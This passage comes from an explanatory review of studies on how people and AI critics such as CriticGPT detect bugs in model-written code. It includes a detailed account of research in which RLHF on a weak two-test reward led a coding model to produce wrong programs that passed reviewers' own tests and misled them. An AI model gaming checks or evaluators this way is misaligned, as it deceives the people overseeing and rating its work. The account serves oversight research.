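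The result does not support claims about programmers in general. McAleese and colleagues write that CriticGPT outperforms "representative humans" at difficult bug detection, which readers could easily mistake for a claim about all qualified people. The contractors had a median of five years' experience, so about half had less, and nobody matched them to programs in their own field. The study does not show whether OpenAI would have gained more by sending each program to a specialist than by giving its existing contractors a critic. If missing knowledge was a major cause of the misses, specialists might have closed much of the gap.

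The baseline may also overstate how many bugs contractors catch in everyday rating. Writing a critique forces a reviewer to look for problems and state them. A contractor who only has to rank two answers can settle for an overall impression, and might miss bugs they would have found while writing a critique.

### A comparison with students reading C code

People miss bugs in much simpler settings too. *Decoding Logic Errors* (2023) compared students with two OpenAI models, GPT-3 and GPT-4, at judging short pieces of C code. The students detected 49.1% of the bugs, while GPT-3 detected 87.3% and GPT-4 detected more. But the students were better at recognising correct code, which they did 92.8% of the time, compared with 79.4% for GPT-3 and 42.2% for GPT-4.

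This resembles the pattern in OpenAI's study, where people missed more bugs than the models did but raised fewer false alarms. The students passed most of the code they saw, whether or not it was correct, while GPT-4 found fault with more than half of the correct programs. Ranking the reviewers by catch rate alone would hide the difference in false alarms.

These figures also imply that a reviewer's approval is useful but weak evidence that a program is correct, because the catch rate is only about one half. Suppose that 30 of 100 programs contain a bug. Reviewers with the students' rates would pass about 15 of those 30 and about 65 of the 70 correct ones. About 15 of the 80 programs they passed would therefore be faulty, so their approval would lower the chance of a bug from 30% to about 19%.

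The students' 49.1% is only a rough guide to how OpenAI's contractors would perform, since the contractors had more experience and faced harder bugs in a different language. The models' answers covered only twelve combinations of program and bug type, so a few unusually easy or hard programs could have changed the results substantially. The study also compared different reviewers on the same code, rather than code by people with code by models.

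### Whether bugs are harder to see when a model wrote the code

OpenAI's study cannot settle this. Models wrote all the programs, and the two sets of bugs differ both in who made the mistakes and in how researchers selected them.

A language model's mistakes may be harder to notice than a human programmer's. In Mahmud's study of hardware designs, language models acting as reviewers missed a model's mistakes more often than they missed small mechanical changes. But people may not miss the same mistakes, and a mechanical change is a poor stand-in for a human programmer's mistake.

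Practitioners' experience suggests that the bugs peculiar to models are not the most troublesome. *Bugs in Large Language Models Generated Code* (2024) sorted the mistakes of earlier models into patterns and surveyed practitioners about them. Respondents found most of the patterns easy to diagnose, even though they differed from the mistakes people make. The main exceptions were misinterpreting the request and missing a corner case, which were also the patterns most like human mistakes. Gao and colleagues, who report 34 respondents, also include unconfirmed assumptions among the bugs that are hard to diagnose.

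However, practitioners can only report bugs they eventually noticed, so surveying them has the same weakness as a test built from previously caught bugs. According to the study, model-written code can look correct at first glance and mislead users, depending on how complex the code is and how experienced they are.

Several 2026 experiments tested the narrower question of whether people review code differently when they believe an AI wrote it. In the largest, *Where AI Use Is Normalized, Author Seniority but Not AI Disclosure Biases Code Review* (Butler, Murphy-Hill and colleagues, 2026), 447 software engineers at Microsoft reviewed the same four pieces of code, for a total of 1,788 reviews. Three pieces came from earlier studies and contained two or four planted bugs each. The fourth was AI-generated and had no planted bugs. For each reviewer, the researchers randomly varied whether the accompanying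 message said the author had used AI, and whether the author was a junior or a very senior engineer.

The AI label had no detectable effect on how reviewers rated the code, how competent they thought the author was, or how many comments they left. Nearly all of these engineers used AI to write code themselves, so the label may have seemed unremarkable to them. Some may not have noticed it, although reviewers mentioned AI more often in their feedback when the label was there. But reviewers judged identical code to be of higher quality, more readable and more secure when it seemed to come from the senior engineer.

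Butler and colleagues did not report how many of the planted bugs the reviewers found. Many reviews seem to have been cursory. Comments were optional at first, and some participants left none even on code with planted bugs, so the researchers began to require at least one. That rule applied to 45% of the reviews, but reviewers could meet it without identifying a bug. Engineers taking part in a study may also be less careful than those who will have to maintain the code.

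In *Same Scrutiny, More Time*, Khojah, de Oliveira Neto and colleagues (2026) used an eye tracker to measure the attention of 32 practitioners from 20 organisations as they reviewed four Python files of about 77 lines each, with up to ten minutes per file. People had written all the code before ChatGPT and GitHub Copilot existed, and the researchers had added faults to it. They labelled some passages as the work of an invented AI tool and rotated the labels, so that some participants saw a passage with the label and others saw it without.

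Participants looked at labelled code for longer than unlabelled code, up to 60% longer when the code was more complex. Their eyes moved in steps of about the same length on both, which Khojah and colleagues interpret as a sign that they read both equally thoroughly. Twenty of the 32 said afterwards that they had judged both kinds by the same criteria. Fourteen used the prompt printed in the label, either to check the code or as background.

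Khojah and colleagues cite earlier work in which people who spent more time looking at buggy code also found more bugs. But they did not measure detection themselves, and they told participants that nobody would assess their performance, which may have made the participants less thorough than usual. They also cite a study in which reviewers looked less at the code and more at the tests when they thought a machine had written a patch, which would be risky when incorrect code passes its tests.

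In these two experiments, only the label on the code changed. In *Human Reviewers' Attitudes Toward LLM-generated Security Patches*, Iannone, Camporese and colleagues (2026) showed 111 master's students and 14 professionals four real security holes, each with two patches that passed the relevant tests, one written by GPT-4o and the other by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. After participants had picked the better patch, the researchers told them, falsely, that a person had written one of the two, and let them choose again.

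Iannone and colleagues measured which of two patches people preferred. Some participants switched to the patch they now believed a human had written, and a few admitted the bias, but most ignored the information. These preferences don't give a catch rate, because a participant could choose the better patch while overlooking a fault in it.

The design of *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) fits the question better. Participants used a coding agent, a model that writes and edits code on request, to complete a function in a Python program. The researchers controlled whether the agent's code was correct, had a defect that the visible checks exposed, or had a silent defect that passed those checks. To find a silent defect, participants had to read the code carefully, think through the requirements or run their own tests. They could also question the agent and edit its code. Each participant worked under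 all three conditions and saw the results of their first three solutions before starting a second round.

Comparing silent defects with exposed ones shows how much people depend on the checks. Any change between the two rounds shows whether people become more careful after learning what they missed. Silent defects are also a fairly realistic version of what a contractor faces when a program runs without errors but does the wrong thing. However, an agent supplied the code in every condition, so the design cannot show whether people would have noticed the same defect more easily in a colleague's work.

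Whether bugs are harder to see when a model wrote the code is still largely untested. The experiments that varied the apparent author did not count the bugs people found. OpenAI's baseline did, but it had no human-written programs for comparison. *Plausible Is Not Enough* (2026), which examines how reviewers decide to approve AI-written changes, also describes the evidence comparing these decisions for human and AI authors as limited.

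A direct test would start with a task that both a person and a model have solved correctly. Researchers would put the same bug into both solutions and give each to reviewers who don't know who wrote it. If reviewers caught the bug less often in the model's version, that would mean the surrounding code helps to hide it. To learn whether models also make mistakes of a kind that people tend to overlook, researchers would need bugs that people and models introduced themselves. They would have to find these bugs with hidden tests, because a sample of bugs found by reviewers would leave out the ones that reviewers miss.

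## Measuring right-or-wrong verdicts under a time limit

Researchers can also ask reviewers a simpler question, which is whether the program is correct. The reviewer answers yes or no without writing a critique, and researchers check the answer against hidden tests, so nobody has to decide whether a comment describes the right bug.

Each verdict has one of four outcomes:

| | Reviewer says "correct" | Reviewer says "wrong" |
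|---|---|---|
| Program is wrong | wrong code accepted | catch |
| Program is correct | correct code accepted | correct code rejected |

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) uses "false positive rate" to mean the share of wrong programs that people accept, because a positive verdict in the study is "correct". In most work on finding bugs, a positive is a reported bug, so a false positive is the opposite mistake of reporting a bug in correct code.

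Reviewers in this design only have to judge a program right or wrong, so they get credit for a catch more easily than in OpenAI's contractor baseline, where reviewers had to point out the bug. A reviewer who flipped a coin for each program would catch about half of the wrong ones, so the catch rate means little without the share of correct programs that the same reviewers accepted.

### Ten students and 250 programming problems

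Wen and colleagues studied whether RLHF makes a model's mistakes harder for people to notice. They first trained Deepseek-Coder-7B, a small coding model, to imitate the reference solutions in APPS, a collection of algorithmic problems with an average of 34 tests each. They then trained it further with reinforcement learning and had people judge programs from before and after that step. A program counted as correct only if it passed every test.

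The reviewers were mainly computer science or electronic engineering students with Python experience. Wen and colleagues hired twenty, gave each ten practice programs, and dropped those who were careless or seemed to be copying answers from ChatGPT, which left ten. These ten were probably more careful than an unscreened group.

The researchers sampled 250 problems and collected one program per problem from each version of the model. Students had ten minutes to judge each program and could run it on their own inputs. No student saw the same problem twice or knew which version had written the code. Students rated their confidence that the program was correct as 0%, 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%, and any rating above 50% counted as accepting it. A rating of 50%, or "unsure", on a wrong program therefore counted as catching the error.

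A student earned $9 for being right with full confidence, $4 for being right with 75% confidence, $2 for being unsure or for being wrong with 75% confidence, and $1 for being wrong with full confidence. This scheme rewards bluffing, because a student with no idea whether a program works earns an average of $5 by claiming certainty, $3 by claiming 75% confidence and $2 by answering "unsure". Wen and colleagues designed it to discourage "unsure" answers, and they warn against treating the confidence levels as real probabilities.

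| | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong programs accepted | 29.6% | 47.9% |
| Wrong programs caught | 70.4% | 52.1% |
| Mistaken verdicts on all programs | 31.3% | 45.7% |
| Average time per program | 540 seconds | 558 seconds |

The first two rows cover only problems that both versions got wrong, so the difference can't come from one version failing on harder problems than the other. After the model's training, the students approved its programs 14.3 percentage points more often, but the share of correct programs barely changed. A company that tracked only approval would have thought the model had improved.

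The students kept up their effort on the later programs, spending slightly longer on them and writing slightly more tests with more varied inputs. But the average times for the earlier and later programs were both close to the 600-second limit, so many students probably ran out of time. By comparison, OpenAI's contractors typically took about fifty minutes.

The students also rejected many correct programs. About 35% of the initial model's programs were correct. If the students accepted 29.6% of the other 65%, those mistakes account for about 19 of the 31.3 points of error. The remaining 12 points must come from correct programs that the students rejected or were unsure about, or roughly a third of all correct programs. This is an estimate, because the acceptance rate comes from a subset of the problems, but it suggests that the students had trouble judging both correct and incorrect programs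 and weren't simply lenient.

The sample is small. The acceptance rates come from roughly 100 problems with one verdict per program, so chance alone could move each rate by nine or ten points in either direction. Wen and colleagues also compared each student's overall error rate before and after the training. The increase was only just significant (p = 0.049), so a difference this large would appear slightly less than 5% of the time if the training had no effect. Nine of the ten students made more mistakes on the later programs, which is harder to attribute to chance, since ten coin tosses give at least nine heads only about 1% of the time. The increase is probably real for these students and programs, but its size is uncertain.

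### How wrong programs passed the reviewers' own tests

Wen and colleagues did not have enough human ratings for this task to train a reward model, so they instead rewarded the language model whenever its program passed the two simplest APPS tests for the problem. They chose this rule because reviewers in a pilot study wrote an average of only 2.4 tests per program and avoided complicated inputs such as very large numbers. To find the simplest tests, they counted how many of the initial model's attempts passed each test and picked the two with the most passes.

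The two-test reward had a correlation of 0.59 with the students' verdicts, close to the 0.63 between one student and another. A program's actual correctness correlated less well with the verdicts, at 0.49. Training on this reward therefore pushed the model towards code that would satisfy a typical reviewer, whether or not it worked.

In one of the paper's examples, the program receives a list of 1s and −1s and several ranges of positions. For each range, it must print 1 if reordering the whole list could make the numbers in that range add up to zero, and 0 otherwise. The answer is 1 if the range covers an even number of positions and the list has enough of each number to fill half of them.

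Shortened and with new names, the core of the initial model's program looks like this:

```python
values.sort()

def answer(left, right):
    if values[left - 1] + values[right - 1] == 0:
        return 1
    return 0
```

The code sorts the list and then adds only the first and last numbers of the range. The mistake is easy to find because all the logic is in one small function, which never checks whether the range covers an even number of positions.

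After reinforcement learning, the model wrote something closer to this:

```python
queries.sort(key=lambda query: query[1])
total, results = 0, []
for i in range(n):
    total += values[i]
    while queries and queries[0][1] <= i:
        left, right = queries.pop(0)
        results.append(1 if total == values[left - 1] else 0)
results += [0] * len(queries)
```

This version sorts the ranges by where they end and keeps a running total. It answers each range when the loop counter reaches the range's end, and gives 0 to any that are left over. The counter starts at 0 but the positions start at 1, so a range that extends to the end of the list is always left over and gets 0. The full program is harder to follow than this excerpt because it has no helper functions, updates an unused counter, and stores the original order of the ranges but never restores it.

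The initial model's program passed 58.3% of the hidden tests, and the later one passed only 26.8%. Yet the later program passed every test that its reviewer wrote. Four invented tests show how that can happen:

| List | Range | Right answer | Initial program | Later program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 1 | 1 to 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1, −1, 1 | 1 to 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1, 1, 1 | 1 to 3 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1, −1 | 1 to 2 | 1 | 1 | 0 |

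A reviewer who tried only the first three tests would reject the initial program and accept the later one, which is worse. The later program fails the fourth test, which is no more complicated than the others, so one well-chosen test would have helped the real reviewer more than several extra minutes. Presumably the reviewer didn't try a range like that, or worked out the wrong answer for it.

Wen and colleagues report that this pattern extended beyond the example. Wrong programs from the initial model typically failed the first test a reviewer wrote, while wrong programs from the later version could pass all three to five tests. The later programs also had fewer helper functions and more branches and loops, so reviewers relied more on testing and less on reading.

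The later programs also contained fewer of the familiar slips that reviewers look for first, such as reading past the end of a list. One of the paper's examples of such a slip shows a weakness of right-or-wrong verdicts. The initial model's program for a ticket queue looked one and two places back in a list, and reviewers quickly rejected it because they expected an error at the start of the list. Python raises no error there because it counts negative positions from the end of the list, so the program reads the wrong customer's banknote. The verdict counted as a catch because the program was wrong, even though the reviewers had misunderstood how it would fail.

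### Whether ordinary RLHF caused the rise

In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) examined the experiment's code and argue that the training was unrealistic. It limited both the problem descriptions and the model's answers to 384 tokens, which truncated roughly a third of the descriptions. For comparison, the altered answers in OpenAI's training data averaged 396 tokens.

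Training under a limit that cuts off the end of long programs favors short, dense code, because a program missing its last lines will usually fail. Dense code is harder to read, which could explain some of the students' extra mistakes. A model that has seen only part of a problem may also learn to write code that handles the easy cases and fails on the rest.

Chandna and colleagues did not test this explanation on programming or repeat any of the human judgements. They reran only the training for a reading task from the same paper, in which the model answered questions about a story. The flaws there were more serious, because the model saw too little of each story to work out the answer in about 86% to 88% of cases, and the reward model saw none of the story. When they supplied the full stories, switched to a newer model and had it reason before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during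 training, whereas it had stayed at around 50% in the original experiment.

According to their post, Wen and colleagues consider cut-off text and limited information realistic features of human evaluation. Chandna and colleagues object that the paper presents its training as standard but never mentions these choices.

In the original paper, Wen and colleagues also trained the model with a correct reward, given only for passing every test, and had people judge the results on 160 of the 250 problems. More programs were correct, and acceptance of wrong code rose much less than with the two-test reward. If the same length limits applied, as seems likely, the limits alone cannot explain the main result, though they could have made it worse in combination with the two-test reward. A model given only half a problem can often pass two easy tests, which earns the two-test reward but would seldom earn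 the correct one.

Another reason to be careful about blaming ordinary RLHF is that the reward came from two fixed tests, which the researchers chose to imitate these reviewers' habits, rather than from a reward model trained on human ratings. The setup is closer to Zhang's experiment with weak tests than to the training of a commercial assistant. It is good evidence that rewarding code for passing superficial checks can produce code that gets past superficial reviewers, but weaker evidence about how often normal training has that effect. Chandna and colleagues don't dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead people, but they doubt that this study shows how strong the effect is.

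Ten screened students, given ten minutes per program, accepted about 30% of the wrong programs from one model and 48% of those from another. These rates still measure how often the reviewers missed bugs, whatever made the second model's code so convincing. Even the lower rate is high for people who could run the code and were paid for correct verdicts.

### Wrong assertions that most people accept

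In *Programmers Are Poor and Overconfident Judges of LLM-Generated Assertions*, Kaufman, Murali and colleagues (2026) asked 86 Python programmers, two thirds of them professional developers, to judge assertions written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. An assertion is a line of code that stops a program with an error if a stated condition is false. Each participant saw ten functions that they could assume were correct, each with an assertion about its output, and judged whether the assertion was right. An assertion was wrong if it could raise an error on a correct output.

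The participants recognised 73.9% of the correct assertions but only 49.0% of the incorrect ones. In a batch with equal numbers of both, about 41% of the assertions they accepted would be wrong. The students who judged C code in *Decoding Logic Errors* had almost the same catch rate, 49.1%, but were much better at recognising correct code.

The largest gap came from a function that returns the items two lists have in common, sorted and without duplicates. 92% of participants recognised the correct assertion, but only 10% spotted the incorrect one. If one list contains 1, 1 and 2 and the other contains 1 and 4, the function correctly returns a list with a single 1, but the faulty assertion requires two 1s and raises an error. The assertion includes sorting and membership in both lists, so it seems to match the description. A reviewer would notice the fault only by thinking of a list with a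 repeated item.

Participants who caught a wrong assertion spent an average of 123 seconds on it, compared with 97 seconds for those who accepted it. Some participants may therefore have missed errors because they stopped too early, even without a ten-minute deadline. But people who have found an error may also spend extra time confirming it, so the difference doesn't prove that more time would have helped.

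In a follow-up, Kaufman and colleagues had ten programmers talk through their reasoning. In 18 of the 29 cases where they decided that an assertion was wrong, they had worked through an input that would break it. When they relied at least partly on intuition, they were wrong in 7 of 12 cases. These numbers are small, and the researchers had picked some of the most difficult functions, but the results fit the example with the list of 1s and −1s, where reaching the right verdict depended on trying the right input.

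Participants rated their confidence at about 4 out of 5 whether their verdicts were right or wrong, and the researchers found no evidence that experienced programmers judged more accurately. Explanations written by a model did not help overall. When an explanation left out one of the assertion's conditions, participants were less accurate than with an exact explanation and more confident than with no explanation. This matters for rating chatbot answers, which usually come with a fluent explanation of the code.

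Older models wrote the assertions, and the researchers selected functions for which the models had produced both a correct assertion and a plausible incorrect one. The 49.0% therefore applies only to mistakes that were not obvious. Judging a one-line assertion is also a different task from judging a whole program.

People also tend to accept plausible code in research programming. *LMR-BENCH* (2025) measures how well AI agents reproduce code from papers on language models. It reports that its annotators often labelled unfamiliar but plausible solutions "logically correct" even when the output was wrong. Unit tests were more accurate than people at judging the code.

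### Picking the correct program from a pair

Preference data usually records which of two answers a contractor preferred, so accuracy at choosing between programs is closer to what a reward model learns from. Separate verdicts give a rough idea of it. Suppose a reviewer judges the two programs independently, picks the one they accept, and tosses a coin if they accept or reject both. If one program is correct and the other wrong, the chance of picking the correct one is:

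0.5 + (share of correct programs accepted − share of wrong programs accepted) ÷ 2

The acceptance rates from the study by Kaufman and colleagues give 0.5 + (0.739 − 0.510) ÷ 2, or about 61%. The rates for the students who read C code give about 71%.

People who compared two programs did better. In *Learning Code Preference via Synthetic Evolution* (Liu, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024), 18 software developers chose between a correct and an incorrect solution to the same short Python task. Three developers judged each of the 660 pairs, and their majority verdicts were 84.9% accurate, counting undecided pairs as half right.

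The majority of developers picked the correct program in about 75% of pairs and the wrong one in about 6%, while about 19% were undecided. If a company forced the developers to choose, some of the undecided pairs would become errors.

A company that collects only one developer's rating per pair would probably get less than the 85% accuracy that a majority of three reaches. If the developers' mistakes were independent and there were no ties, a majority of three would reach 85% with individual accuracy of only about 76%. But developers tend to miss the same bugs, so voting probably helps less than this and individual accuracy is probably somewhat higher.

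Comparing two programs is easier in some ways than judging one alone. Reviewers can start with the lines that differ, and an input that makes the programs print different results proves that at least one is wrong. Liu and colleagues also guaranteed that exactly one program in each pair was correct. Contractors have no such guarantee, and when both programs contain bugs, even a careful comparison rewards a buggy program.

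Two other features of the study may have affected the score. The correct program always came from a person and the wrong one from a language model, so developers could have picked up on differences in style. The researchers also removed comments from the code, which took away some of the reassuring text that comes with a real answer. Putting comments back made their preference models less accurate at judging correctness, and the researchers suggested that comments can make faulty code look better, but they did not test this on the developers.

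The best language model in the comparison, Llama 3.1 405B, picked the correct program 68.9% of the time, well below the developers' rate. OpenAI found that models caught more bugs than contractors, but on a different task. Here, the developers could test short programs by hand, while the models had only the text of the code. These results are for models from 2024 and are no guide to current ones.

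The developers spent an average of 6.8 minutes on each correctness task, and none reported low confidence in any answer. As in the experiment by Kaufman and colleagues, a company could not have identified which ratings to doubt by asking people how sure they were.

Their accuracy also depended heavily on the kind of fault. When one program in a pair had a security hole that an automatic analyser could detect, the developers rated the two programs equally secure about 74% of the time and chose the safer one only about 23% of the time. Their score of 59.7% comes mostly from the half marks given for ties. If a company asks such reviewers which program is better, security will have little influence on most of their ratings.

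## Training a critic and choosing how many problems it reports

A critic could point out bugs that reviewers overlook, but the contractors who rate its critiques miss bugs too, so training could reward the critic for missing the same ones. OpenAI largely avoided this by training CriticGPT on code with inserted bugs. The contractors who compared the critiques had inserted the bugs themselves, so they knew what a good critique should mention.

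### How OpenAI trained CriticGPT

McAleese and colleagues started from a model in the GPT-4 family and trained CriticGPT in much the same way as ChatGPT, with critiques in place of answers. They sampled several critiques of each program, and contractors rated the critiques and ranked them by overall quality. The researchers trained a reward model to predict the rankings, then used an optimisation algorithm called PPO to adjust the critic so that its critiques scored higher with the reward model.

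In the `n_lists` example, the contractor who inserted the bug would rank a critique that explains it above one that criticizes the function's name. After training on many such comparisons, the reward model should give higher scores to critiques that identify a real and serious fault. It has to score them using only the program and the critique, because ordinary code comes with no record of its bugs.

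Unaltered answers are less useful for this training because many contain no severe bug. Contractors may also be unable to check an obscure claim about an unfamiliar library, so they may choose the critique written in the better style.

To find out how much the inserted bugs mattered, the researchers trained some critics only on comparisons of unaltered code. These critics did far worse on both inserted and previously caught bugs. The result for previously caught bugs is stronger evidence, since poor scores on inserted bugs might only reflect a lack of practice with them. McAleese and colleagues suspect that contractors disagreed too often about critiques of unaltered code and that this made the reward model worse. However, GPT-4 rather than contractors did the scoring in this test, and the researchers did not follow up with human ratings.

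CriticGPT and ChatGPT started from the same pre-trained model, but CriticGPT received less further training. The researchers gave both models the same instructions for writing critiques, which they had adjusted by hand so that ChatGPT would follow the required format. CriticGPT's advantage therefore doesn't come from a larger underlying model or better instructions.

A company could also try to get a better critic by using a larger model. McAleese and colleagues trained critics of several sizes and compared them with versions of ChatGPT of the same sizes. CriticGPT missed inserted bugs substantially less often. By extending the trend for ChatGPT, they estimated that to match CriticGPT it would need about 30 times as much compute for pre-training, the first and usually most expensive stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text.

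The figure of 30 is rough, as the researchers acknowledge, because it extrapolates the trend beyond the largest model they trained. It also applies only to inserted bugs, the kind CriticGPT was trained on. The saving in compute was probably smaller for natural bugs.

### What a preference win rate measures

McAleese and colleagues report many of their results as preference win rates. In each pair of critiques, the one with the higher overall rating wins, and a tie counts as half a win. If a critic wins 50 of 100 comparisons, ties 26 and loses 24, its win rate is 63%. Two equally preferred critics would each have a win rate of 50%.

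| Comparison | Kind of bug | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| CriticGPT against contractors | inserted | more than 80% |
| CriticGPT against contractors | previously caught | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT against ChatGPT | previously caught | 62.7% |

The researchers don't print an exact number for the first row, but the top mark on their chart is 85%. For the other two rows they give 69% confidence intervals, which extend two or three points on either side. The usual 95% intervals would be about twice as wide, but both would still be above 50%.

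The chart also uses Elo scores, a rating system best known from chess. The difference between two scores gives the expected win rate:

P(raters prefer A to B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R(B) − R(A))/400))

This is the Bradley–Terry formula on a different scale. A lead of 100 points corresponds to a win rate of 64%, 200 points to 76%, and 300 points to 85%. On previously caught bugs, CriticGPT leads both the contractors and ChatGPT by about 90 points, so raters seem to have liked ChatGPT's critiques about as much as the contractors'.

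None of these win rates is a catch rate. Suppose raters cared only about the known bug, preferred whichever critique pointed it out, and called a tie when both or neither did. The win rate would then be:

0.5 + (A's catch rate − B's catch rate) ÷ 2

With this formula, a win rate of 62.8% means the catch rates differ by about 26 percentage points. One critic might catch 80% of the bugs and the other 54%, or they might catch 40% and 14%. The win rate is the same in both cases, although a company would care a great deal about the difference.

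OpenAI also instructed the real raters to favor accurate, comprehensive and concise critiques that avoided nitpicks, so when two critiques both catch the bug, the tidier one will win. OpenAI attributes CriticGPT's 63% win rate against ChatGPT partly to fewer nitpicks and hallucinated bugs. This difference can't explain CriticGPT's similar win rate against contractors, whose reviews contained far fewer of both than CriticGPT's.

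In a separate comparison, raters preferred reviews by people who had CriticGPT's help to reviews by unaided people about 60% of the time. Some press reports mistook this win rate for a measure of how much better people reviewed code. According to heise online's *CriticGPT*, people who use both CriticGPT and ChatGPT for coding "perform 60 percent better" than people who use only ChatGPT. D'Cruze (2024), in *OpenAI introduces CriticGPT, an AI tool that helps coders identify bugs*, wrote that the model improved code review outcomes by 60%.

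A win rate of 60% means three wins for every two losses, not that assisted reviewers caught 60% of the bugs or 60% more bugs than the others. The comparison group worked without a critic, rather than using ChatGPT as one. OpenAI's announcement may have caused some of the confusion, since it says that people with help "outperform those without help 60% of the time".

### Why longer critiques catch more and are wrong more often

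Longer critiques catch more bugs but also contain more nitpicks and false alarms. Similarly, McAleese and colleagues found that models that hallucinated bugs more often also tended to catch more real ones.

An invented critic shows why. It lists its suspicions with the strongest first. The first comment names the known bug in 50% of programs, and the next three raise the total by 15, 7 and 3 points. The weaker suspicions are also wrong more often, so the four comments have a 10%, 20%, 35% and 50% chance of being false alarms. If those chances are independent, the results are:

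| Comments reported | Known bug caught | At least one false alarm |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 10% |
| 2 | 65% | 28% |
| 3 | 72% | 53% |
| 4 | 75% | 77% |

Including a fourth comment raises the catch rate by three percentage points and the share of critiques with a false alarm by 24 percentage points. Whether it is worth including depends on how much harm a false alarm does.

Recent models also catch more bugs when they report more problems. Yang, He and colleagues (2026), in *(When) Should a Software Factory be Lights-off?*, asked models to review proposed changes to real projects and rank their comments by severity. Of the bugs that human reviewers had caught before the change was accepted, Claude Opus 5 found 48.3% with its first comment, 71.2% with its first three, 79.6% with its first five and 86.0% with its first ten. As in the invented example, later comments added less than earlier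 ones.

CriticGPT's own critiques show what false alarms look like in practice. McAleese and colleagues ran it on code that a participant in the experiment by Perry and colleagues had written to encrypt and decrypt text. Shortened and with new names, the relevant lines are:

```python
from Crypto.Cipher import AES

def lock(text, key):
    box = AES.new(key, AES.MODE_EAX)
    secret, _ = box.encrypt_and_digest(text)
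    return secret, box.nonce
```

CriticGPT made two specific comments. One was that the code throws away the authentication tag, a short value that lets the recipient check whether anyone has altered the message. This is a real security problem, and it happens at the underscore in the second-last line. The other was that the programmer should have imported the pycryptodome library under its "preferred" name, `Cryptodome`, to avoid a clash with an older library.

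The researchers say that at least one of the comments is a hallucinated bug, but they don't say which. It is most likely the one about the import. The pycryptodome package installs under the name `Crypto`, while a sister package, pycryptodomex, uses `Cryptodome`. A programmer who followed the advice without also changing packages would get an error. The warning is partly right, because the older library also uses the name `Crypto` and the two can clash. A contractor who didn't know these libraries would have trouble telling which comment was right.

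Other comments describe something real but exaggerate its importance. In the file function from the first section, GPT-4's full answer printed a message when an unexpected error occurred. CriticGPT wrote that this could expose sensitive details and lead to "undefined behavior or security risks". Printing errors can leak information on a public server, but the task didn't mention one, and the message would normally go to whoever ran the program. The comment makes a minor point sound about as serious as the flaw in the directory check, so a hurried contractor might treat them as equally important.

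### Searching for a critique of the right length

McAleese and colleagues needed a way to control how many problems CriticGPT reported without training a new model for each setting. They used Force Sampling Beam Search, which generates many critiques of a program and picks one. Beam search builds texts in stages and keeps only the most promising drafts at each stage. Force sampling makes the model comment on another passage even if it would have stopped.

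This works because CriticGPT's critiques have a fixed format. Each comment begins with a quotation from the code, which the researchers call a highlight, and a special mark opens the quotation. If the researchers add that mark to the end of an unfinished critique, the model has to choose another passage and comment on it. The search has five steps:

1. Start with an empty critique, add the opening mark, and have the model write four different continuations.
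2. Score the four critiques with the reward model and keep the best two.
3. Remove the end of each surviving critique if it is only a closing remark, add the opening mark again, and have the model write four continuations of each.
4. Keep the best two again and repeat, for four rounds in total.
5. Compare all the critiques from all four rounds and choose one.

The number of critiques in the final comparison is:

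| Round | Drafts extended | Continuations of each | New critiques | Total so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 2 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 12 |
| 3 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 20 |
| 4 | 2 | 4 | 8 | 28 |

With n continuations, k surviving critiques and d rounds, the search generates n × (k × (d − 1) + 1) critiques in total. Here that gives 4 × (2 × 3 + 1) = 28. The final comparison includes the short critiques from the first round, so the search can return a short one.

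The final choice goes to the critique with the highest value of:

```
rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER * num_highlights
```

The first term is the reward model's score and the last is the number of highlighted passages. `LENGTH_MODIFIER` is a number that the researchers set, and it works as a bonus for each highlight. Suppose the search has produced a critique with two comments and a reward score of 1.0, and another with five comments and a score of 0.4:

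| Length modifier | Two comments, score 1.0 | Five comments, score 0.4 | Chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.0 + 0.2 = 1.2 | 0.4 + 0.5 = 0.9 | two comments |
| 0.2 | 1.0 + 0.4 = 1.4 | 0.4 + 1.0 = 1.4 | tie |
| 0.3 | 1.0 + 0.6 = 1.6 | 0.4 + 1.5 = 1.9 | five comments |

The three extra comments lower the reward score by 0.6, or 0.2 each. The longer critique wins whenever the bonus per comment is more than 0.2.

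McAleese and colleagues tried four values of the modifier, which gave averages of two, three, four and five highlights per critique. Their standard version of CriticGPT uses the setting that averages four. Higher settings made critiques more comprehensive but also added more nitpicks and false alarms.

The bonus is the same whether a comment is true or false, so the formula relies on the reward model to give critiques with false comments a lower score. The reward model learned from contractors' rankings. If contractors tended to believe a certain kind of false comment, the reward model would probably score critiques containing it too highly, and a large modifier would lead to more of these comments in the chosen critiques.

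The researchers also ran the search on ChatGPT with the same reward model. ChatGPT's critiques became more comprehensive, averaging four to seven highlights depending on the setting, but they still contained more spurious claims than CriticGPT's did at its stricter settings. The search can only choose among the critiques a model writes, so the critic's training still mattered.

### CriticGPT without the search

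The version of CriticGPT without the search could be less comprehensive than the production version of ChatGPT on previously caught bugs. McAleese and colleagues think this was because training had made the critic more cautious and because ChatGPT had received considerably more training data and compute. The more cautious critic reported fewer problems but was right more often about the ones it did report.

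To separate these causes, they trained another version of ChatGPT on less data, with a setup closer to CriticGPT's. Even without the search, CriticGPT caught more problems than this version on the previously caught bugs and made fewer spurious claims. CriticGPT's training method was therefore better than ChatGPT's at the same scale, and production ChatGPT's additional training probably explains much of its advantage in comprehensiveness.

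Training on inserted bugs also had a drawback. Compared with ChatGPT, the version without the search did relatively better on inserted bugs than on previously caught ones. According to McAleese and colleagues, it had learned to leave out many types of error that were rare among the inserted bugs. A critic may therefore fail to report a kind of mistake that contractors seldom think to insert, even if the original model could have spotted it.

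The search made critiques more comprehensive on both kinds of bug. CriticGPT's 62.7% win rate against ChatGPT was measured with this search, using the critique with the highest reward model score out of 28, while ChatGPT had no search. The win rate therefore reflects the whole system, and some of the lead comes from extra computation during review.

### How many comments are worth reporting

McAleese and colleagues did not know which setting would be best for training, because collecting ratings and training a model at each one was too expensive.

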